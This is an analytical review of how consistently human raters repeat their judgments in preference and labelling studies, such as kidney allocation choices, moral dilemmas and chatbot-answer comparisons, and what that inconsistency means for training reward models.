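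The least stable group is harder to interpret, because random answers alone would produce much of its profile. If a rater tosses a coin for every comparison, her fitted model contains only sampling error, spread over all eight features. When those errors are independent and similar in size, her entropy averages about 1.8, close to the maximum. She would appear to weigh nearly every feature even though she considered none of them, and her models would shift from one session to the next.

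The main evidence that this group reweighed the features has a further weakness. It comes from a measure called model shift, which adds up the squared changes in feature importance between consecutive sessions:

$$M_j = \sum_{i=2}^{j} \lVert w_{i-1} - w_i \rVert^2$$

Here $w_i$ is the list of feature importances in session $i$. Each term is zero or more, so the total can never fall. In the least stable group, the total had a correlation of 0.74 with the session number. This is weak evidence of lasting change, because sampling error makes every term positive, and the total would have risen steadily even for a rater whose true weights never moved. A better test would be whether the importances in the fifth session are further from those in the first session than from those in the fourth.

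The two measures used to form the groups are also correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.65, and 300 of the 404 raters fell into the two groups where both measures were high or both were low. Noisy answers are one plausible reason, since they directly lower response stability and also make the fitted models less alike.

Attendance may also have affected the grouping. Total model stability adds one term for each pair of consecutive sessions, so the 86 raters with exactly three valid sessions could score at most 2, while those with five could score up to 4. Raters with fewer sessions also saw each repeated pair fewer times, which inflates response stability. If the analysis did not adjust for this, some people would have been classified as having steady answers and shifting models only because they left early.

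### Predicting the choices

To see how instability affects a trained model, Keswani and colleagues trained three kinds of model to predict raters' choices. Two were small neural networks, trained separately for each rater on 80% of her choices and tested on the rest. One of these used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn patients' scores into choices, as a reward model does with answers' scores. The third was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which they trained on half of all the raters' pooled choices.

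The Bradley-Terry network's error rate was on average 16 percentage points higher for the group with unsteady answers and shifting models than for the group in which both were steady. The unsteady group's error rate was also 11 points higher than that of the two mixed groups. The other network gave similar results.

Part of this difference follows from how the researchers formed the groups. They sorted raters by how much their answers and fitted models varied, then tried to predict choices from the same sessions. A rater's inconsistency limits how well any model can predict her choices, even one with her exact weights. The higher error therefore shows that inconsistent people are hard to predict, but not that the network learned the wrong preferences for them. Showing that would require comparing the network's error with the error that the rater's inconsistency makes unavoidable.

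The pooled GPT-2 model learns one set of preferences from many people, which is closer to how developers usually fit reward models. It made more errors than the individual networks in all four groups. Its error was only 0.05 higher for the least stable raters than for the most stable, and 0.03 higher for the most stable raters than for the mixed groups. A pooled model can fail to predict a rater because she is inconsistent or because she consistently disagrees with other people. The second reason probably mattered more for the most stable raters.

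Keswani and colleagues also tested whether predictions get worse with time. They trained a Bradley-Terry network on one session of a rater's choices and measured its error on her later sessions, in batches of ten comparisons. For the least stable group, error rose the further the comparisons were from the training session when they trained on the first, third or fourth session. When they trained on the second, the rise was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

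A regression in the paper's appendix gives the slopes for all four groups. The table sums the regression's coefficients to show how much each group's error rate rises per unit of the logarithm of the number of comparisons since training.

| Group | Trained on session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady answers, steady models | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Steady answers, shifting models | −0.001 | 0.006 | 0.025 | −0.005 |
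| Unsteady answers, steady models | 0.014 | 0.014 | −0.003 | 0.022 |
| Unsteady answers, shifting models | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.023 |

With natural logarithms, a slope of 0.012 means that error rises by about 4 percentage points from the first batch after the first session to the last batch of the fifth session. For the most stable group, it rises by about 2 points. Both increases are small compared with the 16-point difference between the two groups.

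The pattern would also be surprising if changing weights were the main cause. Raters with unsteady answers but steady models supposedly changed their weights very little. Yet predictions for them deteriorated about as fast as for the least stable group after training on the first or fourth session, and faster after training on the second. After training on the second session, predictions deteriorated faster even for the most stable group than for the least stable one.

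For the least stable group, the slope was steepest in the models trained on the fourth session, which had only the fifth session left to predict. Their slope of 0.023 amounts to a rise of about 4 points over the fifth session's 60 comparisons. Sessions lasted about 22 minutes on average. The second type of network also had its steepest slope for this group when trained on the fourth session, at 0.039. Few people change their moral views in 22 minutes, so tiredness or wandering attention is a more likely cause. Either could also have contributed to the slopes for earlier sessions. The estimate is uncertain because at most 132 people reached the fifth session, and they were divided among four groups.

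Keswani and colleagues note that preferences may shift further over longer periods. The study's eight days are short compared with the typical contract for preference data, which lasts about six weeks, and much shorter than the time a reward model fitted to such data may stay in use. Keswani and colleagues also note that members of the public choosing between hypothetical patients may not decide as medical professionals would.

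### Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart

Moral judgments of a different kind change about as much. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people about six dilemmas in which one person's death would save five others. The 288 people in the final sample rated each act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", then rated it again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names between sittings to make the stories harder to recognise.

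Between 8% and 20% of people reversed their judgment by crossing the midpoint of the scale, depending on the dilemma, with an average of 14%. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale. Although 54% of people reversed at least one of their six judgments, most of them reversed only one or two.

The 8 to 20% range for the dilemmas and the 6 to 20% range for kidney choices measure different things. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared one answer with one later answer, while the kidney figures count departures from a rater's most frequent choice, which are rarer than disagreements between two of her answers. The dilemma scale also had a neutral midpoint, which the kidney raters did not have, and another 11% of the ratings moved onto or off it. Counting those moves, about 25% of judgments changed in kind within a week, close to the 18 to 23% disagreement between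 two answers on the controversial kidney pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' second study.

At a third sitting, another week later, the 241 people who remained in the sample had about five times the odds of reversing a judgment if they had already reversed it in the first week. If people had changed their minds for good after the first week, most of them should have kept their new answers. Choice noise would produce repeated reversals if some dilemmas were close calls for some people, who would then keep crossing the midpoint.

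Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also asked people whether they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it with someone. About 16% said they had, and these people accounted for only 19% of the reversals between the first two sittings. People don't always notice or remember why they changed their minds, so the true share of reasoned changes could be higher. But people's general willingness to revise their beliefs, measured with a questionnaire, did not predict who would reverse a judgment.

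## Repeated judgments of text and of chatbot answers

The kidney raters chose between short lists of facts, whereas reward models learn from choices between pieces of text. Researchers have seldom asked the same person to choose between the same two texts twice. The closest test is in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people compared chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories.

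### Two chatbot answers, three days apart

The participants supplied a personal profile, some recent questions and a list of things they had done in the past month. For each question, one of three chatbots wrote two answers, one with access to nine entries from this record and one without. One participant had a presentation due the next day and asked when to work on it. Using the entries, the chatbot proposed a slot around noon, because the record described this person as most productive then. In its other answer, it suggested two work blocks and asked what time it was. The participant called the answer written without the entries much better.

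Ten participants judged some of their pairs again three days later. The table adds 95% confidence intervals to their results.

| First preference | Same answer preferred again | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 84% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 74% |
| Both together | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 77% |

The interval for slight preferences includes 50%, so these raters may have done no better than guessing. The difference between the rates for strong and slight preferences is 15 points, with an interval from −7 to 37. If the two kinds of preference were equally repeatable, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in six. Strong preferences are plausibly steadier, since the kidney raters were also steadier when one patient had a clear lead, but these 75 comparisons alone could not establish that.

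The intervals are also too narrow, because just ten people made all the choices. If choices by the same person had a correlation of only 0.1, the interval for the overall rate would run from about 53% to 80%.

Ties add further uncertainty because the researchers counted a match only when the rater preferred the same answer both times. A rater who first preferred A and then called the answers about the same would count as inconsistent, although she never preferred B. Ties made up 18% of the judgments in the main dataset. If they were as common among the repeats, they would account for 13 or 14 of the 24 mismatches, and raters who had a preference both times would have kept it in about 83% of cases.

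The way the pairs were chosen could have raised or lowered the rate. Each participant began with 100 candidate pairs, and an AI model selected the 15 whose answers differed most in ways that the stored memories explained. Ordinary preference data contain more pairs of near-identical answers, which should be harder to judge the same way twice. But a choice between very different options can still be hard, as the kidney studies showed with patients who differed in every feature.

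Because of the repeat test, the researchers kept only the "much better" pairs for their reward model, which left 291 of 673 expressed preferences. Twenty-nine repeats are weak evidence for discarding more than half of the data, and slight preferences still carry some information even at a repeat rate of 58.6%. By the conversion formula for repeat agreement, that rate would correspond to a rater who picks her favourite 71% of the time, compared with 85% for strong preferences.

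### Similarity ratings, minutes apart

Raters seem to have been much more consistent in the repeat test in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. The eight raters scored the overall similarity of two chatbot answers in one round, and their similarity in meaning and in form a day later. Each rater saw three pairs twice in each round. The two scores for a pair matched exactly in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 19 for meaning and 18 for form, and they never differed by more than one point.

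Much of the contrast with the memory study comes from how the researchers counted matches. On a five-point scale, a person who picked scores at random would land within one point of her earlier score 52% of the time. Two different raters in this study came within one point of each other in 78% of their overall ratings. The rate of exact matches for overall similarity is 67%, almost the same as the 68% in the memory study. A one-point move can also matter more on a preference scale, where it turns "A slightly better" into "about the same", a change that would be counted as a mismatch in the memory study.

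The tasks also differ. The similarity raters had written definitions of all five scores and worked examples, and some of the features they judged, such as headings and lists, were easy to see. Participants in the memory study chose which answer they would rather receive, with no criteria for weighing a personal touch against a clearer layout. People may well be more consistent when describing two texts than when choosing which they prefer.

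The delay was also far shorter. Both rounds together took about an hour, so the minimum gap of twelve items between a pair and its repeat was roughly nine minutes. Swapping the positions of the two texts protects less against memory here than in a preference test. Similarity is the same in either order, so a rater who remembers giving a 3 can give it again, whereas to repeat a preference she has to remember which text she chose.

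Neither study varied the scale, the task or the delay on its own, so their results can't show how much each contributed. Asking both questions at both delays about the same pairs of answers would help separate their effects.

### Labels two weeks apart

Researchers in natural language processing have been repeating judgments for longer, though most of these judgments are labels for a single text. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowd workers label 200 short texts, drawn equally from four existing datasets, and label them again two weeks later. The workers judged whether a text was offensive; whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective; whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither; and whether an expression referred to something.

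| Task | Labels to choose from | Same rater, both sittings | Two different raters | Highest possible kappa for the same rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% | 0.54 |
| Entailment | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% | 0.59 |
| Reference | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% | 0.61 |

Overall, raters chose the same label again 74.2% of the time. Abercrombie had earlier found almost the same rate, 74.5%, for hate-speech labels over a similar interval. The new figure comes from 3,200 repeated labels, far more than the 75 comparisons in the memory study. But the researchers picked texts on which earlier raters had often disagreed, so the rate for a whole dataset would probably be higher.

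Abercrombie and colleagues expected raters to be more consistent on the two social tasks, offensive language and sentiment, because they thought disagreement there would reflect people's settled views. But agreement was higher for offensive language and reference, and they concluded that these samples were easier. Another explanation is that these two tasks had two labels while the others had three, and chance matches are more likely with fewer labels. The last column of the table corrects for this by assuming that raters used every label equally often, which gives the highest possible kappa for each agreement rate. On that assumption, offensive language drops from second place to last.

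A few careless raters are unlikely to explain the inconsistency. The raters' individual rates ran from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Even if all 16 raters were equally consistent, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points when each judged 200 texts. General inattention is still possible, and Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that some crowd workers may not have concentrated.

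They also used repeated judgments to try to explain why raters disagree. If raters give the same answers again but disagree with each other, the question is probably subjective. If they also contradict themselves, it may be ambiguous or difficult, or the labels may be poor. To test this, two researchers classified the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The classification was not significantly related to how much raters agreed with each other or with themselves. The idea may still be right, because the two researchers often disagreed about how to classify the texts. Their kappa was 0.47 for entailment, 0.26 for offensive language and close to zero for reference.

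### Ranked translations

Comparisons of machine translations are closer in form to preference data. The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), an annual contest between translation systems, first had people score translations from 1 to 5. Bojar, Federmann and colleagues (2016) recall in *Ten Years of WMT Evaluation Campaigns* that the organisers gave this up because the scores were inconsistent and raters used the scale in very different ways. From 2007 the organisers asked raters to rank several translations of the same sentence from best to worst, usually five at a time, which yields ten pairwise comparisons.

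*Findings of the 2013 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2013) reports a kappa of at most 0.65 when the same rater judged a comparison again and at most 0.40 between two different raters. The workshop's organisers had repeated some comparisons on different screens to check consistency. Raters could call two translations equal, so each comparison had three possible outcomes. If all three were equally common, a kappa of 0.65 would mean that raters gave the same judgment again 77% of the time. If ties were very rare, it would mean about 83%.

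The time between repeats probably varied widely. In the 2015 contest, raters averaged just under five minutes per batch of three rankings, and some worked for more than 24 hours in total (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015, *Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*). A repeated sentence could therefore come up within minutes or on another day.

In 2015 the contest organisers merged translations that differed only in capital letters, punctuation or spacing, partly because they expected this to make rankings more consistent. A chatbot that writes several answers to one prompt will also produce some near-duplicates, and a developer who leaves them in the data should expect lower repeat agreement. According to the ten-year review, agreement on rankings fell rapidly as sentences got longer, whereas agreement on yes-or-no judgments of short phrases was very high. Most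 chatbot answers are much longer than one sentence. If length has the same effect on them, agreement will be lower than the results for translated sentences suggest.

### Longer intervals

Abercrombie and colleagues found two papers that compared different intervals between repeated judgments. In 2010, Li and colleagues had people match words between a text and its translation, then do it again after one week, two weeks or a month. Consistency fell steadily as the interval grew. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found the same in 2017 for ratings on a scale, over intervals from a few minutes to a few days. People forgetting their first answers could explain both results. Real changes of mind could also contribute, although few people are likely to change their minds about word matches in a month.

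In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) describes one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert did this three times for each myth, with five weeks to ten months between attempts. Kappa was between 0.47 and 0.73 for where segments began, but only between 0.17 and 0.29 for the labels. The expert had devised the labels, so unfamiliarity with them can't be the reason. In two of the myths, the expert often began the same label one step earlier or later than before. A study of one person can't show how common this is, but it does show that someone can repeat one part of a judgment much better than another.

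### Comparison with the kidney choices

The next table puts the main results on the same scale. For the labelling tasks, kappa again assumes equal use of every label.

| Judgment | Time between sittings | Repeat agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two chatbot answers, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 3 days | 68% | 0.36 |
| Labels for short texts, Abercrombie and colleagues | 2 weeks | 69% to 81% | 0.49 to 0.61 |
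| Two translations, Bojar and colleagues (2013) | Varied | At most 77% to 83% | At most 0.65 |
| Controversial kidney pairs, Boerstler and colleagues' second study | Within a session and up to 2 weeks | 77% to 82% | 0.54 to 0.64 |
| Uncontroversial kidney pairs, same study | The same | 98% to 99% | 0.96 to 0.98 |

The evidence doesn't justify ranking preferences between chatbot answers as the least stable, although their measured rate is the lowest. Their interval reaches 77%, the bottom of the range for the controversial kidney pairs, and treating ties differently could raise the rate above 80%. The kidney raters also had much more practice, since they saw each controversial pair up to twenty times and every patient was described by the same five features.

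The gap between the two kinds of kidney pairs is larger than the differences between subjects, so the choice of items matters a lot. The kidney study used pairs chosen to divide people, Abercrombie and colleagues used texts that had already divided people, and the memory study used answers chosen to differ. None of these is a random sample of the data a reward model trains on.

The language labels differ from the kidney choices in why people disagree with each other. On the kidney pair that split raters almost evenly, two people would disagree about half the time, but one person disagreed with herself only about a fifth of the time. In the labelling study, two people disagreed 33% of the time and one person disagreed with herself 26% of the time. So if the two sittings were independent, about three quarters of the disagreement between people in that study would have occurred even if they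 all had the same tendencies.

Nobody yet knows which pattern is more typical for preferences between chatbot answers. PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, contains some repeated items, but few preference datasets include the same comparison judged twice by the same rater. Repeated judgments are also rare in language processing research as a whole. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers in the field and found 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves, more than half of which concerned machine translation. Fifteen gave too little information to work out the interval between sittings, and most of the others repeated the judgments within a single session.

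A few hundred repeated judgments would give a much better estimate. If the true rate is 68%, about 330 independent repeats would narrow the confidence interval to plus or minus five percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between strong and slight preferences seen in the memory study, researchers would need about 150 repeats of each. They would need more if each person supplied several.

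## Why the same rater gives a different answer

A rater may reverse her choice because she values the two answers about equally, because she has no opinion about them, or because she works out her preference from scratch each time someone asks. Tiredness, mood or practice at the task can also change her answer. Any of these can lower repeat agreement, but their effects should differ when researchers change the time between ratings, the wording or the number of repeats.

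| Cause | What it predicts when the rater sees the comparison again |
|---|---|
| Near-indifference | Reversals are most common on close calls. She still picks her favourite more often than not, and a longer interval makes no difference once she has forgotten her first answer. |
| No opinion | Repeat agreement is about 50% at any interval. |
| A preference formed while answering | Agreement is higher when the wording and setting stay the same than when they change. |
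| Fatigue, stress or mood | Answers agree while the state lasts and may differ once it passes. |
| Learning the task | Early answers differ from later ones, and the later ones agree with each other. |

### Close calls and missing opinions

Raters who are nearly indifferent between two options choose inconsistently, and the Bradley-Terry model already allows for this noise. Near-indifference would explain why the kidney raters reversed themselves most often on close calls.

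In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that people answer some survey questions without having an opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. According to a review by Ghafouri and colleagues, Converse found low correlations between the answers the same people gave to several political questions at different times. People may give non-attitudes to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of answers changes sharply when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. Raters in a comparison task without that option have to choose even when they have no opinion.

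With only a few repeats, weak preferences and missing opinions look the same. Suppose a rater sees many comparisons twice and gives the same answer both times on 68% of them. She may have an 80% chance of picking her favourite on every comparison, or she may be certain about 36% of them and guess on the rest. Showing each comparison three times doesn't distinguish these cases, because in both she would give three identical answers on 52% of comparisons. With ten showings, she would give ten identical answers on 11% of comparisons if she had weak preferences throughout, but on 36% if she were certain about some and guessed on the rest.

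Even if we show a rater the same two poems ten times, we can't tell whether they have no opinion or think the poems are equally good, since either way they would pick each poem about half the time. We could tell by comparing each poem with a third, much worse one. A rater who thinks the first two are equally good would reliably pick either of them over the third, while a rater with no opinion would still be guessing.

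### Preferences formed while answering

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment. The political scientist John Zaller gave a similar account of political opinions in 1992. He argued that a person holds many conflicting considerations and answers from a sample of those that come to mind.

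Suppose 60% of the things a rater might think of favour poem A. If she answers from the first one that occurs to her, she picks A 60% of the time, and her answers on two occasions agree 52% of the time. If she thinks of nine, each drawn independently, and goes with the majority, she picks A 73% of the time, and her answers agree 61% of the time. More thought makes her answers steadier even though her views are the same in both cases.

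This process looks the same as choice noise when the question is repeated exactly, but differs from it when the context changes. Ghafouri and colleagues cite experiments in which people chose one option but gave the other a higher numerical score, and in which they decided differently when given a 90% survival rate than when given a 10% mortality rate. A rater may likewise favour one chatbot answer when her instructions begin with warmth and the other when they begin with accuracy. If the instructions never change, she could have high repeat agreement even though a small rewording would reverse her choice.

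### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues combine these ideas in a taxonomy of the responses that raters give.

| Category | What lies behind the response | Typical sign | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Very different answers about content that gives no basis for a preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Whichever considerations were prominent at the time | Answers that change with wording or context | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
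| Measurement artifact | A failure of the task, such as misreading | A score that makes no sense, such as praise for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater's values or tastes, which may not be fully settled | Similar answers over time and across wordings | Train on it, and keep differences between people |

Asking a rater the same question again can't reveal every problem with their judgment. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could repeat their own answers perfectly even though they are judging different qualities.

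Ghafouri and colleagues measured how common inconsistency is in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to help with various requests. The researchers used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar prompts judged by the same rater, and called a pair inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

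These figures overstate how often raters contradicted themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. A rater who gives different scores to different answers is expressing a preference between them. The median of 56% seems to come from a much larger set of pairs, since a robustness check at the same similarity threshold found 55% of 43,933 pairs inconsistent. Many of these pairs probably also contain different answers to one prompt, because PRISM's participants scored several answers to a message.

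Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves considered only three of those pairs equivalent. In the other four, they expected raters to find one prompt more harmful, such as a question about pupils' personal details compared with one about how a school records grades. The percentages in the paper's appendix imply that in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as expected.

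The three equivalent pairs are a fairer test. The same rater's scores within a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's control systems while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to suppress its automatic shutdown.

Even on this pair, raters may have seen a real difference. They scored the version that mentioned ignoring alarms 15 points higher on average, whereas random inconsistency would have left the averages about equal, as they were for the other two pairs. The wording therefore affected their judgments, but it's debatable whether that was a mistake. It's also unclear how many of the large gaps were due to wording, because some would have appeared even if people had rated identical prompts twice.

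### The 44 identical answers in PRISM

In 44 PRISM cases, a rater gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer from the same chatbot to the same prompt. The average gap was 35 points. These cases are the closest thing in the paper to a repeat test. Ghafouri and colleagues read each one and assigned it to a category.

| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
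|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar remarks | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of taste or judgment | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Moral or political questions | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Requests to produce something | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 44 | 25 (57%) | 14 (32%) | 4 (9%) | 1 (2%) |

One rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers called this a non-attitude. Another rater gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They called this a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. A chatbot that repeated the user's question received 47 and 1, and they attributed the 47 to careless reading.

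Greetings are linked to non-attitudes partly because of how Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases. They asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content, and decided that nobody could about a greeting. But a rater might score a greeting low one time for adding nothing and high another time for having nothing wrong with it, which would make this a constructed preference. The researchers acknowledge that non-attitudes and constructed preferences can produce identical behaviour, and that others might classify borderline cases differently.

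The 57% also isn't an estimate of how many PRISM ratings are non-attitudes, because the sample contains only inconsistent cases. Estimating that would require knowing how often raters gave similar scores to identical answers. The sample provides little support for the paper's claim that the problem is common in judgments about values, since only four of the 44 cases concerned moral or political questions.

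The time between the ratings is also unclear. Some messages come from the middle of a conversation, such as thanks for advice about investing. People seldom type such a remark twice and get exactly the same reply, so some cases may be two copies of one answer scored in the same sitting. All 44 cases involve scores, so a rater's standard or her use of the scale could have changed without changing which of two answers she would choose.

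### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent raters affect the overall verdict in PluriHarms. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random set of her ratings}}$$

Raters below the median ratio gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than raters above it, and a rater's ratio had a correlation of −0.65 with their average harm rating. According to the paper, removing the raters with high ratios reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments, so collecting more ratings won't cancel it out.

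However, the ratio measures how differently a rater scores different prompts, not whether she changes her mind. Suppose five prompts about self-injury range from a request for safety advice to a request for instructions. A strict rater scores them 90, 95, 100, 100 and 100, while a permissive rater scores them 10, 30, 60, 80 and 100. If a random set of either rater's scores has a variance of 1,200, their ratios are about 0.01 and 0.89. The permissive rater looks far less consistent, although each might give the same scores if asked again. Filtering by this ratio could remove people who draw finer distinctions or object to fewer requests, and make the remaining group look stricter.

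In the paper's analysis, differences between themes accounted for about half of the variation in the ratio that raters' demographic and other traits didn't explain, and differences between raters accounted for only about a tenth. This fits the explanation that the ratio depends largely on how varied the prompts in a theme are.

The flipped verdicts are also hard to interpret without a comparison group. In a simulation with panels of five raters, using only the half with low ratios changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the half with high ratios changed it on 11. Removing a random half would also change some verdicts, especially on prompts that divided people evenly, and we would need that number to tell whether 17 is unusual. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting by these measures improves a reward model.

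### Is a 75% tendency a preference?

Defenders of random utility models such as Bradley-Terry can argue that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a real but weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but object that the rater could also pick A 75% of the time because they have no opinion or because of features of the task.

The reply is fairly strong for a single rater. If she has no opinion and the order of the answers is random, she should pick A about half the time, so a steady 75% is evidence that she favours it. But a preference dataset usually pools one choice from each of many people. If half the raters always pick A and the other half guess, A also wins 75% of the time. Treating this as a weak preference shared by everyone would hide that every rater with an opinion prefers A.

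Differences in task instructions can make a single rater's firm preferences look weak. A rater might always pick A when the instructions mention warmth and never when they mention accuracy. If 75% of her instructions mention warmth and the rest mention accuracy, she picks A 75% of the time. A model that ignores the instructions would predict a weak preference for A, even though she has a firm preference under each instruction.

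The proposed screening could create the opposite problem by discarding weak preferences. The paper's formal framework assumes that a rater with a real preference will almost always repeat her answer under equivalent conditions, and that agreement near 50% indicates non-attitudes. But a rater who picks her preferred answer 75% of the time will repeat herself only 62.5% of the time. The paper recommends at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. Over 20 items, she would match herself about 12 or 13 times, compared with 10 for someone guessing. Chance could easily produce that difference, so a threshold strict enough to remove most guessers would also remove many raters with weak preferences.

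### Secretly swapped choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how well raters know what they have chosen. Fifty people recruited online each made 20 comparisons between chatbot answers from a public preference dataset. After half of these choices, participants saw one answer on a new page, were told they had selected it, and were asked why it was better. For each person, four of these ten times, it was the answer they had rejected.

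Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people didn't object to any. One participant had chosen an answer explaining how Lucifer became associated with Venus, the morning star. When the page instead showed the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Some participants noticed more than they reported. Nine who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. In 69 of the 200 justifications (34.5%), participants gave reasons that fitted their original answer, even though the page showed the other one. The reasons fitted the swapped answer in 42 cases (21%) and were too vague to match to either answer in 71 (35.5%). AI models did most of this sorting, with manual checks.

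The experiment shows that raters often have a poor memory of which text they picked and can readily defend one they rejected. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that a rater remembers her choice or made it for the reasons she gives. However, the page showed only one answer, so participants had to compare it with their memory of a text they had just read. They might have noticed more swaps if both answers had stayed on the screen.

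Wu didn't measure repeat agreement and lists it as future work. A rater who likes concise answers might forget which text she chose but choose it again whenever she sees both. Another might remember her choice and later change her mind. The swaps also came after participants had chosen, so they wouldn't have affected the original labels. The 91% is therefore neither an error rate for preference data nor a realistic rate for the paper's separate experiment on corrupted training labels.

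Wu cites earlier studies in which people who accepted a face they had not chosen as their own choice tended to choose that face later. Reminding raters of their earlier choices in a repeat test could therefore influence their new ones, even when the reminder is wrong.

### Tiredness, stress and mood

A temporary state could change a rater's answers without changing her lasting preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful work may affect many raters in the same way. They suggest that raters under prolonged strain may favour responses that immediately comfort and validate the user, and mark down responses that move quickly to advice.

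Their model describes how such an effect would enter the data. If a fraction $f$ of judgments come from raters in the altered state, and that state raises the chance of picking A by $\delta$, the overall chance of picking A becomes

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

where $p_0$ is the chance without the effect. If 20% of judgments are affected and the shift is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% for A. Adding more raters under the same conditions doesn't remove the bias. It may not even make the bias much easier to measure, because people who share a vendor and a workload may be affected together. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 provide only as much information as 48 independent raters.

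All of these values are hypothetical. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state that they have no direct evidence of such a change in preference raters. They rely mainly on reports about content moderators, who have faced violent material, heavy workloads and little mental health support. Some companies that supply moderators may also supply preference raters, but public sources rarely show how often people move between the two jobs or what they have seen.

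The paper proposes checking whether raters' choices shift as a session goes on or after a run of distressing prompts. Such shifts could also come from changes in the prompts. Researchers could rule this out by having one group of raters judge the same comparisons before and after a distressing batch, and another group judge them before and after a neutral batch.

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, measured possible signs of fatigue in a different task. Three students labelled the sentiment of more than 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement between them, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first of seven main batches to 0.60 in the last. The average run of identical labels also rose, from about 1.4 or 1.5 during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two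 batches, most clearly for two of the three students.

Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs of the same label as a sign that the students were labelling without much thought, but a change in the tweets could have the same effect. If labels come in random order and label $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of them, the average run length is $1/(1-\sum_k p_k^2)$. This is 1.5 for three equally common labels and 1.85 for shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. A batch with more neutral tweets would therefore produce longer runs even if the students read every tweet carefully.

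The time between the students' labels predicted their agreement better than their speed did. They sped up most between the first two batches, while agreement was still high, so speed doesn't explain the later fall. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that academic deadlines made the students spread out their work. But the long gaps were concentrated in the later batches, so their effect is hard to separate from that of tiredness or differences between the batches. Students who labelled a tweet within the same minute may also have been working side by side, which could have helped them agree. Because no student labelled the same tweet twice, lower agreement could mean that each student became less consistent or that they settled into different habits.

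### Learning the task

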